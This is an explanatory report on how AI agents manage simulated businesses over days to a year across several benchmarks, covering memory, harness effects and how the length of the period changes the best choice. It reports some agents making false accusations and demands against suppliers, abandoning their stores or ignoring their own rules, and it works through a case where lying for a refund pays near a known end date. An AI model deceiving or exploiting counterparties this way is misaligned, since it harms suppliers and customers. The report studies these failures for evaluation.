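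Growth also slowed in 13 of the 15 runs, with net assets rising less per day between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Shi and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the agents' decisions got worse, because conditions changed in the meantime. But someone who watched only the first 45 days would have expected too much growth from most of these runs.

### Losing to a simple program

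When a simple program beats an agent, the market must have offered a way to do better. Most models lost money in CEO-Bench, but the baseline's $15.76 million shows that a better result was possible. Any of the agents could have copied the program's approach by writing a few fixed rules in Python and running them every week, but they either didn't find good rules or didn't stick to them.

Chen and colleagues knew how their simulator worked when they designed their baseline program, and they then searched for its best settings. An agent had to discover the valuable customers during a run, while losing money on its mistakes, and couldn't carry what it had learned into the next attempt. The program's result shows that a simple strategy can make a lot of money in this market, but not that a program starting with as little knowledge as the agents would have beaten them.

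The AutoVend result reflects worse on the agents, because the baseline program learns about demand from the same sales records that they do. The program still benefits from decades of research on stock control, and people chose its method because it suited the problem. Its results were also much steadier, varying by about 1% across three versions of the market with different random events, while the agents' results varied by 11% to 46% within a single version.

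For the owner of 20 vending machines, that is a good reason to prefer the program to four of the five agents. But it is little evidence of how they would compare on work outside the program's rules. A stock-control formula can't read an e-mail from a supplier who has gone out of business or notice that an offer is a scam, and AutoVend requires neither. An agent might do best by using such a formula for routine orders and stepping in only when something unusual happens.

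GPT-6.1 Sol's win shows that a current model can do better than a sensible stock-control program over half a year in one simulated market, but three runs are too few to estimate how often the model would fail.

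## How agents keep track of a long run, and how they lose track

Over a simulated year, an agent builds up a history far longer than its model can read at once. The history includes every request the agent makes and every result it gets back, so its length is roughly the number of turns multiplied by the text each turn adds. In E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues gave every model a context of 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns of about 1,058 tokens each, a total of 457,000 tokens, or about three and a half times what its context could hold. Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628 turns and lost nearly nineteen times as much text as its context could hold.

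At the same rates, Opus 4.7 would produce under 4,000 tokens in three days and about 113,000 in a quarter, which would just fit in its context. Gemini 3.5 Flash would fill its context four or five times in a quarter. So an agent that runs for longer has more to do and depends more on whatever its harness provides for keeping old information.

A larger context helps only up to a point. Some models accept a million tokens or more, but models tend to use long inputs less well than short ones, and their performance starts to drop well before the context is full. A long context also costs more because the model processes all of it again at each step.

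### Dropping, summarising and taking notes

The simplest remedy is to drop the oldest text, as the first Vending-Bench did continuously. The harness in E-Commerce Bench instead removes text only when the history reaches 120,000 tokens, dropping the oldest exchanges until it has freed 60,000. It always keeps the instructions and the two latest exchanges. The agent receives these rules in advance so that it can save what it needs.

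A harness can also ask the model for a summary before it cuts the history. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated online store with two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes. When the history reaches 160,000 tokens, ReAct reminds the model to write anything important into a memory document, then cuts the history to the last 30,000 tokens. Hermes has the model summarise its own older history. A summary takes up little room, but the agent loses any detail the model leaves out, and a mistake in the summary can remain after the evidence against it has been removed.

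Most tests also give the agent somewhere to keep notes. Agents running real shops need this as much as those running simulated ones. Anthropic gave note-taking tools to the agent running its office shop because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the context. The agent at Andon Market, another real shop, lost a handbook from its memory.

Notes help an agent remember only if it reads them. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never reread one, although Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it reason. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by putting the agent's notes into its instructions at every turn.

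Agents don't always take notes. In E-Commerce Bench, where the agent could keep up to 20 notes, they accounted for 2.1% of all tool calls. GPT-5.5 used them most, about 135 times per run. Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote one, and it went bankrupt in four of its five runs.

This may help explain why, across 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down as the year went on. An agent that remembered the lowest price it had got from a supplier could hold out for that price the next time, but the harness may have dropped the message with the old price before the agent noted it. Another possible explanation is that the model itself doesn't change during a run, so it can improve only by reasoning about its own records. Fan and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations.

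### Starting each week from a file

For CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues tried two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, and found that neither managed the context reliably enough for a 500-day run. They instead wrote a minimal harness that clears the whole history of the agent's actions at the start of each simulated week. The context then contains only the model's instructions and a memory file, which the agent can edit at any time.

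Suppose the agent raises the price of one subscription plan in week 10 because it suspects those customers hardly notice the price. In week 11 it can still look up the new price and the number of cancellations in the company's database, but not why it raised the price or what it expected to happen. If the memory file contains a line such as "price test, reverse if cancellations pass 10%", the agent can finish the experiment. Otherwise it has to guess whether to keep the new price.

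The stronger models wrote conditional plans like these more often. Chen and colleagues counted how often the word "if" appeared in the agents' memos, and found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used it more than three weaker models did. The count is a crude measure but a relevant one, because a plan that covers several possible futures is more useful to a reader who has forgotten everything else.

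A 500-day run includes about 71 of these clearings, a 90-day run about 12, and a three-day run none. Because the context never contains more than a week of work, a year's worth of text building up in the context can't explain why an agent manages worse in the second half of the run. The cause must be something else, such as the memory file, the state of the company, or a market that has become harder.

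### How the first agents derailed

The models in the first Vending-Bench are long out of date, but Backlund and Petersson recorded the models' failures in enough detail to show how a run goes wrong.

The agent's usual mistake about deliveries was to treat the expected date in a supplier's e-mail as proof that the goods had arrived. It started work on the morning of that date, but the goods sometimes came later in the day. When its sub-agent, which did the physical jobs, reported an error because there was nothing to put in the machine, the agent settled on a wrong explanation.

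In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, the agent also mistakenly thought that ten days without sales would end the run. The actual bankruptcy condition was ten days of unpaid fees. The agent declared the business closed, and when the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. After that it answered every prompt to continue by insisting that the business no longer existed, though it still had $476 of its original $500.

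Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing, but the goods had arrived after the agent's only check of the storage. The agent e-mailed the supplier every day, shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini started describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of issuing them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

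A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery e-mail was dated after its attempt to fill the machine, so it tried again and made some sales.

One plausible reason so few agents recovered is that their own messages fill their context. After weeks of e-mails about a fraud, most of the text the model reads is about the fraud, and the delivery notice that would correct the mistake is a few lines among thousands or has already dropped out. Backlund and Petersson didn't test this, but they did run GPT-4o mini with contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times each, and the agents with more context did worse. Agents used their notes about equally at all three sizes. This is a reason to doubt that more context always helps, but with only one weak model tested, it isn't much evidence that less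 is better.

Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model's context filled up with the day its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context was full after 51 days on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its context filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that memory limits probably didn't cause the breakdowns.

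The low correlation between the day a model's context fills and the day it stops selling depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that a full context causes breakdowns, because a model that writes little on each simulated day gets through more days both before its context fills and before it fails. A delay between the context filling and the breakdown doesn't rule out forgetting either, because the agent starts to lose old text only once the context is full.

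The transcripts are better evidence for Backlund and Petersson's conclusion. The delivery mistakes involved recent orders, and Sonnet's 18-day collapse ended well before its average run had filled the context. In such cases the agent probably had the correct information in its context and misread it.

### What predicted success in YC-Bench

The failures described in the larger studies of 2026 are less dramatic than the letter to the FBI. Agents neglect part of the business, break their own rules, or record something false and act on it for months.

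In YC-Bench, the agent spends a simulated year running a start-up with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns people to them, and pays a payroll that grows each time they complete one. About a third of the clients are hostile. Once the agent accepts a job from one of them, the amount of work at least triples, and the agent will almost certainly miss the deadline. It can identify these clients only from a pattern of failures, and it sees only the last 20 turns of the conversation. The agent can ask for each client's record of successes and failures, but it has to write any rule it draws from that record in its notes to keep it beyond those 20 turns.

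He et al. ran 12 models three times each, with a different random version of the market each time. Five models made a profit on average, and the other seven lost money. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 averaged more than $1 million. These three accepted jobs from hostile clients at about a quarter of the next best model's rate.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies | Notes written per 100 turns |
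|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 |

He and colleagues call the use of notes the strongest predictor of success, but they give no coefficient for it. Their averages for all 12 models give a rank correlation of about 0.65 between writing notes and final funds, where 1 would mean both rank the models in the same order. The number of commands a model issued per turn correlates with final funds almost as strongly, at about 0.58, and 12 models are too few to show that the difference is real. Better models may do more of everything, including taking notes. Taking the notes away would settle whether they help, but He and colleagues didn't run that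 experiment.

Agents can write good notes and then fail to follow them. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them, and over the whole run it averaged about seven at once. The harness showed the model its notes at every turn, so it can't have forgotten the rule. Grok 4.20 noted that it had enough money left for a month, and later, with only enough for six days, it took a job from a client whose previous jobs had all failed. Even Opus 4.6, which rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, once accepted work from a client on its own blacklist.

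Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, wrote about two notes per run and repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted 12 jobs from hostile clients, and all 12 jobs failed. It still finished ahead of Sonnet because it completed enough other work to make up for the losses.

More history in the context didn't reliably help here either. When He and colleagues let four of the models see 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns, GPT-5.4 did best with 20 and the other three with 30, and all four did worse with more. This agrees with the earlier test on GPT-4o mini and makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one weak model, though each setting again had only three runs.

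### Neglect in a supermarket and an online store

In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to locate more exactly where management breaks down. Their agent runs a supermarket for 180 days with a budget of 30,000 and rent of 600 a day, so a shop that bought and sold nothing could pay its rent for 50 days. They report the best run for each of seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 lasted the full period, and Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130 days. The other four closed between days 58 and 73, not long after an idle shop would have. GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth, 24,351, which was less than its starting budget. A hand-written program with access to hidden information reached 131,510.

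Some agents acted on too little information. GPT-5.5 checked everything important before 97% of its orders and price changes, while Grok-4.3 never did. Agents also relied on the information that was easiest to see. Across all the runs, they chose the cheapest of a product's five suppliers 55.6% of the time and the best-quality one 21.5% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Poor goods then led to returns and bad reviews.

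Zhang and colleagues also found that agents did not follow a steady policy. Shops typically sold dozens of different products a day, but the agents looked into or acted on only one to eight of them. They overlooked 33% to 88% of cases where a product was selling especially well or had run out. After acting on a product, GPT-5.5 came back to it within a week 44% of the time, compared with 99% for the program.

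Only one of these weaknesses, the lack of a steady policy, needs a long run to appear. An agent that skips its checks or buys the cheapest goods would do the same in a three-day test, although the test might end before the returns came in. Zhang and colleagues caution that their measures identify weaknesses but don't show how much money each one cost.

MerchantBench includes a simpler measure of whether the agent keeps working. The agent runs an online store for 365 days and gets a chance to act every 12 hours. For every 30-day stretch, Shi, Tao and colleagues calculate the share of these chances in which the agent used at least one of the store's tools. They report the lowest share as the "sustained window rate". An agent that used all 60 chances in most stretches but only 6 in its worst would score 10%.

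Eight models ran three times in each of the two harnesses, starting each run with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit. For comparison, three people with no e-commerce experience each played the full year once, over five real days.

| Who ran the store | Harness | Average final net assets (yuan) | Sustained window rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human beginners | – | 217,610 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Hermes | 59,460 | 22.2% |
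| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hermes | 52,930 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ReAct | 40,890 | 99.4% |
| Rule-based baseline | – | 24,480 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ReAct | 20,660 | 11.1% |

The best combination of model and harness made 27.3% of what the beginners did. The beginners never neglected the store for long, but neither did the rule-based baseline, which made less than half as much as the best agent, so regular attention clearly isn't enough to do well. GPT-5.6 Sol even earned more in the harness where it acted less regularly.

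Shi, Tao and colleagues distinguish operational coherence (continuing to look after the store) from strategic coherence (continuing to pursue the goal and changing the plan when the evidence calls for it). Several models lost operational coherence over the year, and a test a quarter as long would have covered mostly the period when they were more active. In its ReAct runs, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of its chances to act in the early part and 23% in the late part. Under Hermes, the share fell from 62% to 37%.

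The losses of strategic coherence look more like the old derailments. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store couldn't recover and then did nothing in 355 of its 523 remaining chances to act, although it still had workable options. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that if it removed weak products, their customers would buy the remaining ones. But demand for each product is independent in this simulator, so the removals only lost sales. The store's range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Opus 4.8 made this mistake despite keeping careful notes. It used its memory tool 261 times over three runs and labelled its hypotheses as validated or rejected.

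On day 282 of a year-long run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the last day and stopped filling empty places in the store, although it had 83 days left. It corrected the error only when day 285 had passed and the store was still open. An agent can therefore act for a while as if its run is about to end, and a tester who looked only at its instructions could not tell why.

All three studies predate GPT-6 and the latest Claude models, which may do better. But the models in MerchantBench were current in July 2026, so abandonment and false beliefs were still occurring then.

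### Three courses through the same 500 days

The memos in CEO-Bench show how an agent's strategy can change even when its context resets every week. Chen and colleagues compared the best run from each of three Claude models.

Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plan until late in the run. On day 469 it wrote a program that forecast the company's cash for the remaining weeks under several assumptions about how many customers would renew, including a bad case in which it would cut its running costs. It finished with $12.6 million.

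Claude Opus 4.8 explored as widely as Fable 5 at first and won more customers. Once it had built up a cash reserve, it became passive and collected payments from its existing customers, and partway through the run it had no customers left. Its analysis remained careful. On day 231, it was grouping customers by how long they had subscribed to estimate how many would keep paying. But it was no longer doing much to replace those who left, and it finished with $2.4 million.

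Claude Opus 4.7 pulled back much earlier. In its memos, it repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect cash, and it used a narrower range of tools than the other two. It still finished with only $70,620 of its original $1 million.

Because the harness cleared everything else each week, the agent had to keep any long-term plan in the memory file or work it out again from the company's records. A line written after one bad month, such as "protect cash", could become a permanent policy because the agent no longer saw the circumstances that led to it. The memos fit this explanation, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it, for example by deleting such a line and rerunning the next few months. These are also single runs chosen for their good results. Winding down isn't always a failure of coherence, since GPT-5.6 Sol also let its customers go and finished with nearly as much as Fable 5.

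### When the harness is the cause

Chen and colleagues also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day than in the minimal harness, and both did worse. Each comparison used the same model and simulated company, so a reader who saw only the Claude Code result would have underestimated what Fable 5 could do.

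Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the tools' built-in instructions, which are meant for software work, though they couldn't inspect the tools fully. This seems plausible, because a programming assistant should finish its assigned job and stop, while a manager has to look for problems nobody has mentioned. But the tools may also handle memory differently from the minimal harness, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

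MerchantBench compared two harnesses, Hermes and ReAct. Averaged over the eight models, final net assets were 53.3% higher with Hermes. The gain was 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 187.8% for Qwen3.7-Max, while Kimi K2.6 did 4.1% worse. Qwen3.7-Max rose from sixth place to first, but it had only three results with Hermes, and they varied a lot. Hermes adds tools for planning and running code as well as a different kind of memory, so the overall gain can't be attributed to better memory alone.

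Qwen3.7-Max made nearly three times as much money under Hermes as under ReAct, so the harness had a large influence on how well it managed the year. From the ReAct results alone, the model would seem unable to manage a business for that long. But it became less active under both harnesses, which suggests that the model causes part of the decline.

This makes a quarter hard to compare with a year, because the longer run involves more cuts, summaries and clearings, and each can lose a fact or preserve a mistake. A tester could separate bad memory from bad judgement by stopping a run on day 200 and giving the business, with an accurate set of notes, to a fresh copy of the same model. If the fresh copy did much better than the original over the remaining days, the original's notes or history were probably at fault. If it made the same poor choices, better memory wouldn't have prevented them.

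## How the length of the period changes the best choice

Even an agent with perfect memory and sound judgement should run a business differently for three days than for a year. Some spending takes weeks to pay for itself, and some risks are small on any one day but almost certain to close the business within a year. So if an agent behaves differently when told the period is shorter, the tester has to work out what a competent manager would have done with the same end date before calling the difference a fault.

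### Investments that need time

Suppose an agent can buy a second vending machine on the first day. The machine costs *C*, takes *L* days to install and then earns a margin of *m* a day. If the business runs for *T* days, and *T* is greater than *L*, the agent gains

*m × (T − L) − C*

If the run ends before the machine is working, the agent simply loses *C*. Take a cost of $200, a delay of seven days and a margin of $10 a day. Over three days the purchase loses $200. Over 90 days it brings in 83 days of margin and gains $630, and over 365 days it gains $3,380. The machine breaks even after 27 days, made up of seven days of waiting and 20 days of paying back the $200. (This assumes that the margin stays the same and that nobody would buy the machine at the end.)

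The formula also applies to spending on information. Suppose an agent gives up $50 of profit over ten days to test different prices, and what it learns adds $1 a day to profit from then on. The test loses money in a three-day run, gains $30 over a quarter and gains $305 over a year.

Replacing *T* with the number of days left gives the date to stop investing. The agent should buy the machine only if more than 27 days remain, which means before day 63 of a quarter or day 338 of a year. The last 27 days are 30% of the quarter but only 7% of the year, so even a perfect manager would look more short-sighted, on average, in a run that lasts a quarter.

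### Closing down for the score

An end-of-period effect is a change in behaviour caused by a known end date. Andon Labs tells the agent in Vending-Bench 2 that unrealised profits don't count towards its balance, so the agent has to wind the business down before the year ends to do well.

An agent should stop different activities at different times. Suppose a subscription company spends $40 to win a customer who pays $25 every 30 days, starting 30 days after signing up. Even if serving the customer costs nothing, the company needs two payments to make a profit, so it should stop advertising 60 days before the end. In a 90-day run, it should advertise only during the first 30 days.

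The agent can keep restocking for much longer, in smaller amounts. Suppose a machine sells six cans of soda a day at $2, each can costs the agent $1, and a delivery takes four days. Ten days before the end, the agent has no cans left and is about to place its usual two-week order of 84. When the cans arrive, only six selling days will remain, enough to sell 36. The full order would cost $84 and bring in $72, while ordering 36 would cost $36 and bring in the same $72.

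The best price changes too. If each 2-cent cut in price raises sales by 1.6% of their level at $2, the most profitable price for these cans is about $2.13 while the agent is still reordering. Once it has more cans than it can sell in time, the $1 it paid for each no longer affects the best price, which falls to about $1.63, where the cans bring in the most cash. A tester who didn't know the end date might see empty shelves and falling prices in the last week and think the agent had lost control of the business.

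Chen and colleagues reproduce a cash forecast that Claude Fable 5 wrote on day 469 of CEO-Bench, and it contains such a plan. The agent planned to cut weekly spending on operations, which include customer support, by 80%, from $35,000 to $7,000, over the last five weeks. In the forecast's middle case, 85% of customers still renew. The same plan would be reckless for a company that had to keep operating afterward.

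The end date is a weaker explanation for why GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Customers were billed every 30 days, so anyone still subscribed then could have paid two or three more times. Letting them all go makes sense only if keeping them had begun to cost more than they paid, which is possible in a market where competitors keep improving.

A real company normally keeps operating after a quarter ends, so its managers still have reason to restock and advertise on day 90. A tester who wants to know how an agent would manage an ordinary quarter therefore shouldn't score only the agent's final cash. Counting unsold stock at its purchase price, as the first Vending-Bench did, removes most of the reason to empty the shelves, but gives the agent no credit for customers who will pay next month. A fairer score would include an estimate of what the business could earn after day 90, but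 it would depend on how accurate that estimate was.

### The risk of closing early

Time also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose an agent can follow a safe policy that earns $8 a day or a risky one that earns $12 on each day the business survives. Under the risky policy, there is a 1% chance each day that the business closes for good and earns nothing that day. The agent keeps whatever it has already earned. Over *T* days, the expected income from the risky policy is

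*12 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᵀ) = 1,188 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ)*

| Period | Always safe | Always risky | Chance that the risky business is still open at the end | Safe until 40 days remain, then risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $24 | $35 | 97% | $35 |
| 90 days | $720 | $707 | 40% | $793 |
| 365 days | $2,920 | $1,158 | 3% | $2,993 |

If the agent has to choose one policy for the whole run, the risky policy is better for runs of up to 85 days and the safe one for longer runs. A quarter is very close to that cutoff, so either choice would be reasonable. Over a year, the risky policy earns less than half as much as the safe one.

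An agent that can switch policies does better still. On any one day, the risky policy raises expected income from $8 to $11.88, but carries a 1% chance of losing everything the business would have earned afterwards. The extra $3.88 justifies that risk only if those later earnings are below $388, which in this example is true when 40 days or fewer remain. A perfect planner would therefore be cautious for the first 325 days of the year and then start taking risks. An observer could easily mistake this change for a failure of judgement late in a long run.

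Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, worked out a more general version. Their agent has a budget that rises and falls with its results, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero. Its instructions only tell it to maximise its total gains and don't mention risk. The value of a choice has two parts:

*value = expected result today, with no loss larger than the budget + expected value of the later rounds, if the agent survives*

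An agent with $1 can't lose more than $1, which encourages it to gamble. But if it goes broke, it misses all the later rounds, so it has more reason to be cautious when many rounds are left.

One example is a game with two coins. The player starts with $1. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances, and the game stops if the player runs out of money. In a three-round game, starting with gold gives an expected total of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. In a ten-round game, choosing silver every time guarantees $11. Starting with gold gives a 50% chance of about $20 and a 50% chance of nothing, or about $10 on average, so the player should start with silver.

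Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a small enough budget can prefer the risky action near the end of the period. With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest average reward, and the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. They also prove that an agent with a small budget chooses the safer action if that improves its chance of survival enough. They argue that this condition will usually hold when the period is long, but this argument is informal and depends on the rewards available.

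The proofs assume a single resource, a limited set of possible actions and outcomes, and an agent that knows the odds and plans perfectly. A shop has stock and customers as well as cash, and its manager has to guess the odds. The theory therefore predicts which way a shorter period should push a nearly bankrupt agent, but not the day its behaviour should change.

This can be a problem for the owner even when the agent plans perfectly. If the agent runs up debts and the business fails, the agent's run ends, but the owner may still have to pay them. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a larger penalty doesn't necessarily help, because a player with $1 has the same amount to lose whether the golden coin costs $10 or $1,000. A larger reward for a safe alternative can work, provided that the alternative can't lead to the same bad outcome. A similar conflict arises if the owner cares about next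 year but the agent's instructions cover only this week.

### Dealing with the same people again

Suppose an agent orders from the same supplier every week. It could falsely claim that a delivery never arrived and get a $100 refund, but the supplier would find out and withdraw a discount worth $20 an order. In a three-day run there are no more orders, so the lie earns $100. In a quarter, with 12 more orders to come, it costs $240 in lost discounts, and in a year, with 51 more, it costs $1,020. Honesty is the more profitable policy as long as more than five orders remain. (All of this depends on the supplier remembering the lie.)

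The argument for honesty gets weaker still if both sides know the last day. Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) sets out the standard argument for a game with a known number of rounds. Nobody can punish a player for defecting in the last round, so both defect. In the round before it, each player knows the other will defect next time whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This is called backward induction, and it implies that two players who care only about their own scores should never cooperate, even in a game of 100 rounds.

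In practice, people often cooperate. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. Cooperation was more common in longer games and usually fell to a low level by the last round. With experience, people learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect. That round gradually moved earlier, which is the direction backward induction predicts, but the change could be very slow.

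Embrey and colleagues list several explanations from other researchers. A player may suspect that the other will return any cooperation, which makes it worthwhile to keep cooperating until near the end. Players may also settle for a result close to the best one, look only a few rounds ahead, or care about fairness. The 2013 paper points to a difficulty in the backward induction argument. If the other player cooperates in the first round, they have already done something the argument rules out, so it is unclear what to expect from them next.

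Longer games also make cooperation more valuable, because players have more rounds to benefit from it. In their new experiment, Embrey and colleagues changed the number of rounds while keeping the value of cooperating constant, and cooperation in the first round stayed about the same. For a business, this suggests that the number of days matters only as a rough guide to how much future trade depends on trust.

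Backward induction works only if both sides know when their dealings will end. When an agent runs a business as an evaluation, it may know the end date while its suppliers don't. The suppliers then have no reason to become more careful as the end approaches, so a dishonest agent can exploit their trust until the last day.

The players also have to be told when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that compared language models' choices with the backward-induction prediction for a known end, even though the prompts never told the models that the game would last 15 rounds. The models cooperated in about 90% of their choices throughout, but this doesn't contradict the prediction, which applies only when players know which round is the last.

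When models do know which round is last, their behavior differs greatly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on a set of games that included ten-round cooperation games with a stated end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, since its written reasoning mentions fairness, or may simply not be applying backward induction.

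*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used games that could end after any round. As the chance of ending rose from 10% to 75%, Gemini models became more ruthless, as theory predicts, but OpenAI models became more cooperative. So a tester can't predict from theory alone how a particular model will treat people near the end of a period.

Empty shelves on the last day harm nobody if the business is closing, but a false refund claim takes money from a supplier and is misconduct even if the end date makes it profitable. An agent that is honest in the middle of a long run may be honest only because that is profitable. Its behaviour on the last day, when lying would not reduce its profits, is better evidence of whether it would be honest anyway.

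### Why an agent might act short-term

An agent that does not invest may be responding correctly to the end date. It may instead have misunderstood how much time it has, or be unable to plan that far ahead.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested whether models use a stated deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose it 95% to 100% of the time. With a two-year deadline, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, 82% of the time. A related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, mostly chose whichever option was listed first.

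The Claude models took the smaller sum for every deadline under ten years and switched to the larger one at exactly ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the models were following a rule of thumb, but correct reasoning would produce the same switch, because the larger sum takes ten years to arrive. Their better evidence is that the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both sums arrive in time and the larger one is the obvious choice. Moving the larger payment to year three would be a more direct test, since a model that reasoned correctly about the deadline would then switch at three years.

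An agent can also know the deadline and lose track of the time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract. They reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they were told the limit only at the start, and in 32% when they saw the remaining time at every turn. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was on the number of messages instead of the time, so they were able to negotiate. Showing the remaining time solved only part of the problem, and in some follow-up tests a general warning that time was short worked better than the exact number of seconds.

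Business simulations usually show the agent the date, which should make this less likely, but Qwen3.7-Max still misremembered its last day in MerchantBench.

Other agents know how much time they have and still fail to account for how their current choices affect later results. In *SidConArena* (2026), a trading game, agents made moves that each seemed reasonable alone, but they didn't buy productive assets early enough to benefit from them. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a similar mistake in a simulated labour market, where an agent that thinks only one period ahead bids for work too often and trains too little.

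How much a model reasons before answering may affect its choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to three reasoning models. All three chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game, as the theory predicts. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game. These were a few illustrative trials, and the correct choices didn't always come from correct reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in the ten-round game, but its calculation for the last round counted the full $10 loss even for a player who had less than $10.

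A tester could separate the causes by choosing one period shorter than the break-even point and one longer. The $200 vending machine from the earlier example loses $70 in a 20-day run and gains $130 in a 40-day run, so a competent agent that knows these figures should buy it only in the 40-day run. If the agent refuses both times, the tester can ask it how many days it has left. If it answers "20" at the start of the 40-day run, it has misread its period. If it answers "40" and still expects the machine to lose money, it has failed to work out how much the machine can earn in the remaining time.

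## Experiments that changed the period the agent was given

No published experiment appears to have given agents the same business for a few days in some runs and for a quarter in others. The closest is a side experiment in CEO-Bench, which shortened the software company's run from 500 days to 50. Other researchers have varied the deadline of a negotiation or the chance that a game ends. These comparisons are better controlled, but the tasks are much simpler than running a business.

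### A software company with 50 days

Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days to test whether agents behave differently when told to maximise cash over a shorter period. No model they tested finished with more than its starting $1 million. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even toward a short-term goal.

An earlier version of the results was slightly different. In that version, GPT-5.5 was the only model to make a profit over 50 days, according to *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. The 500-day results also changed.

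| Result | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Models in profit after 50 days | GPT-5.5 only | None |
| Claude Fable 5, best 500-day run | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8, best 500-day run | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5, best 500-day run | $21.3 million | $33,260 |
| Rule-based baseline, 500 days | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

The reason for the revision is unclear. Luck could explain some of the change, since results vary so much between runs, but all three leading models fell by more than 70%. A harder market would normally have lowered the baseline program's result too. The figures could reflect a change to something the agents used and the baseline didn't, such as a tool or a part of the market. The current figures replace the earlier ones, and GPT-5.5's 50-day profit shouldn't count as an established result.

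A loss after 50 days doesn't necessarily mean the agent managed the business badly. Even Fable 5's best 500-day run was well below its starting cash at first, and 50 days leave time for only about one round of monthly payments. If no strategy can make a profit that quickly, the best an agent can do is spend almost nothing and finish just below $1 million. Finishing with $990,000 would then be nearly perfect, but it would count as a loss, just as finishing with $100,000 would. GPT-5.5's earlier profit suggests that a profit was possible, at least in the simulator as it was then. It would be better to compare agents with the rule-based baseline's 50-day result than with the starting cash.

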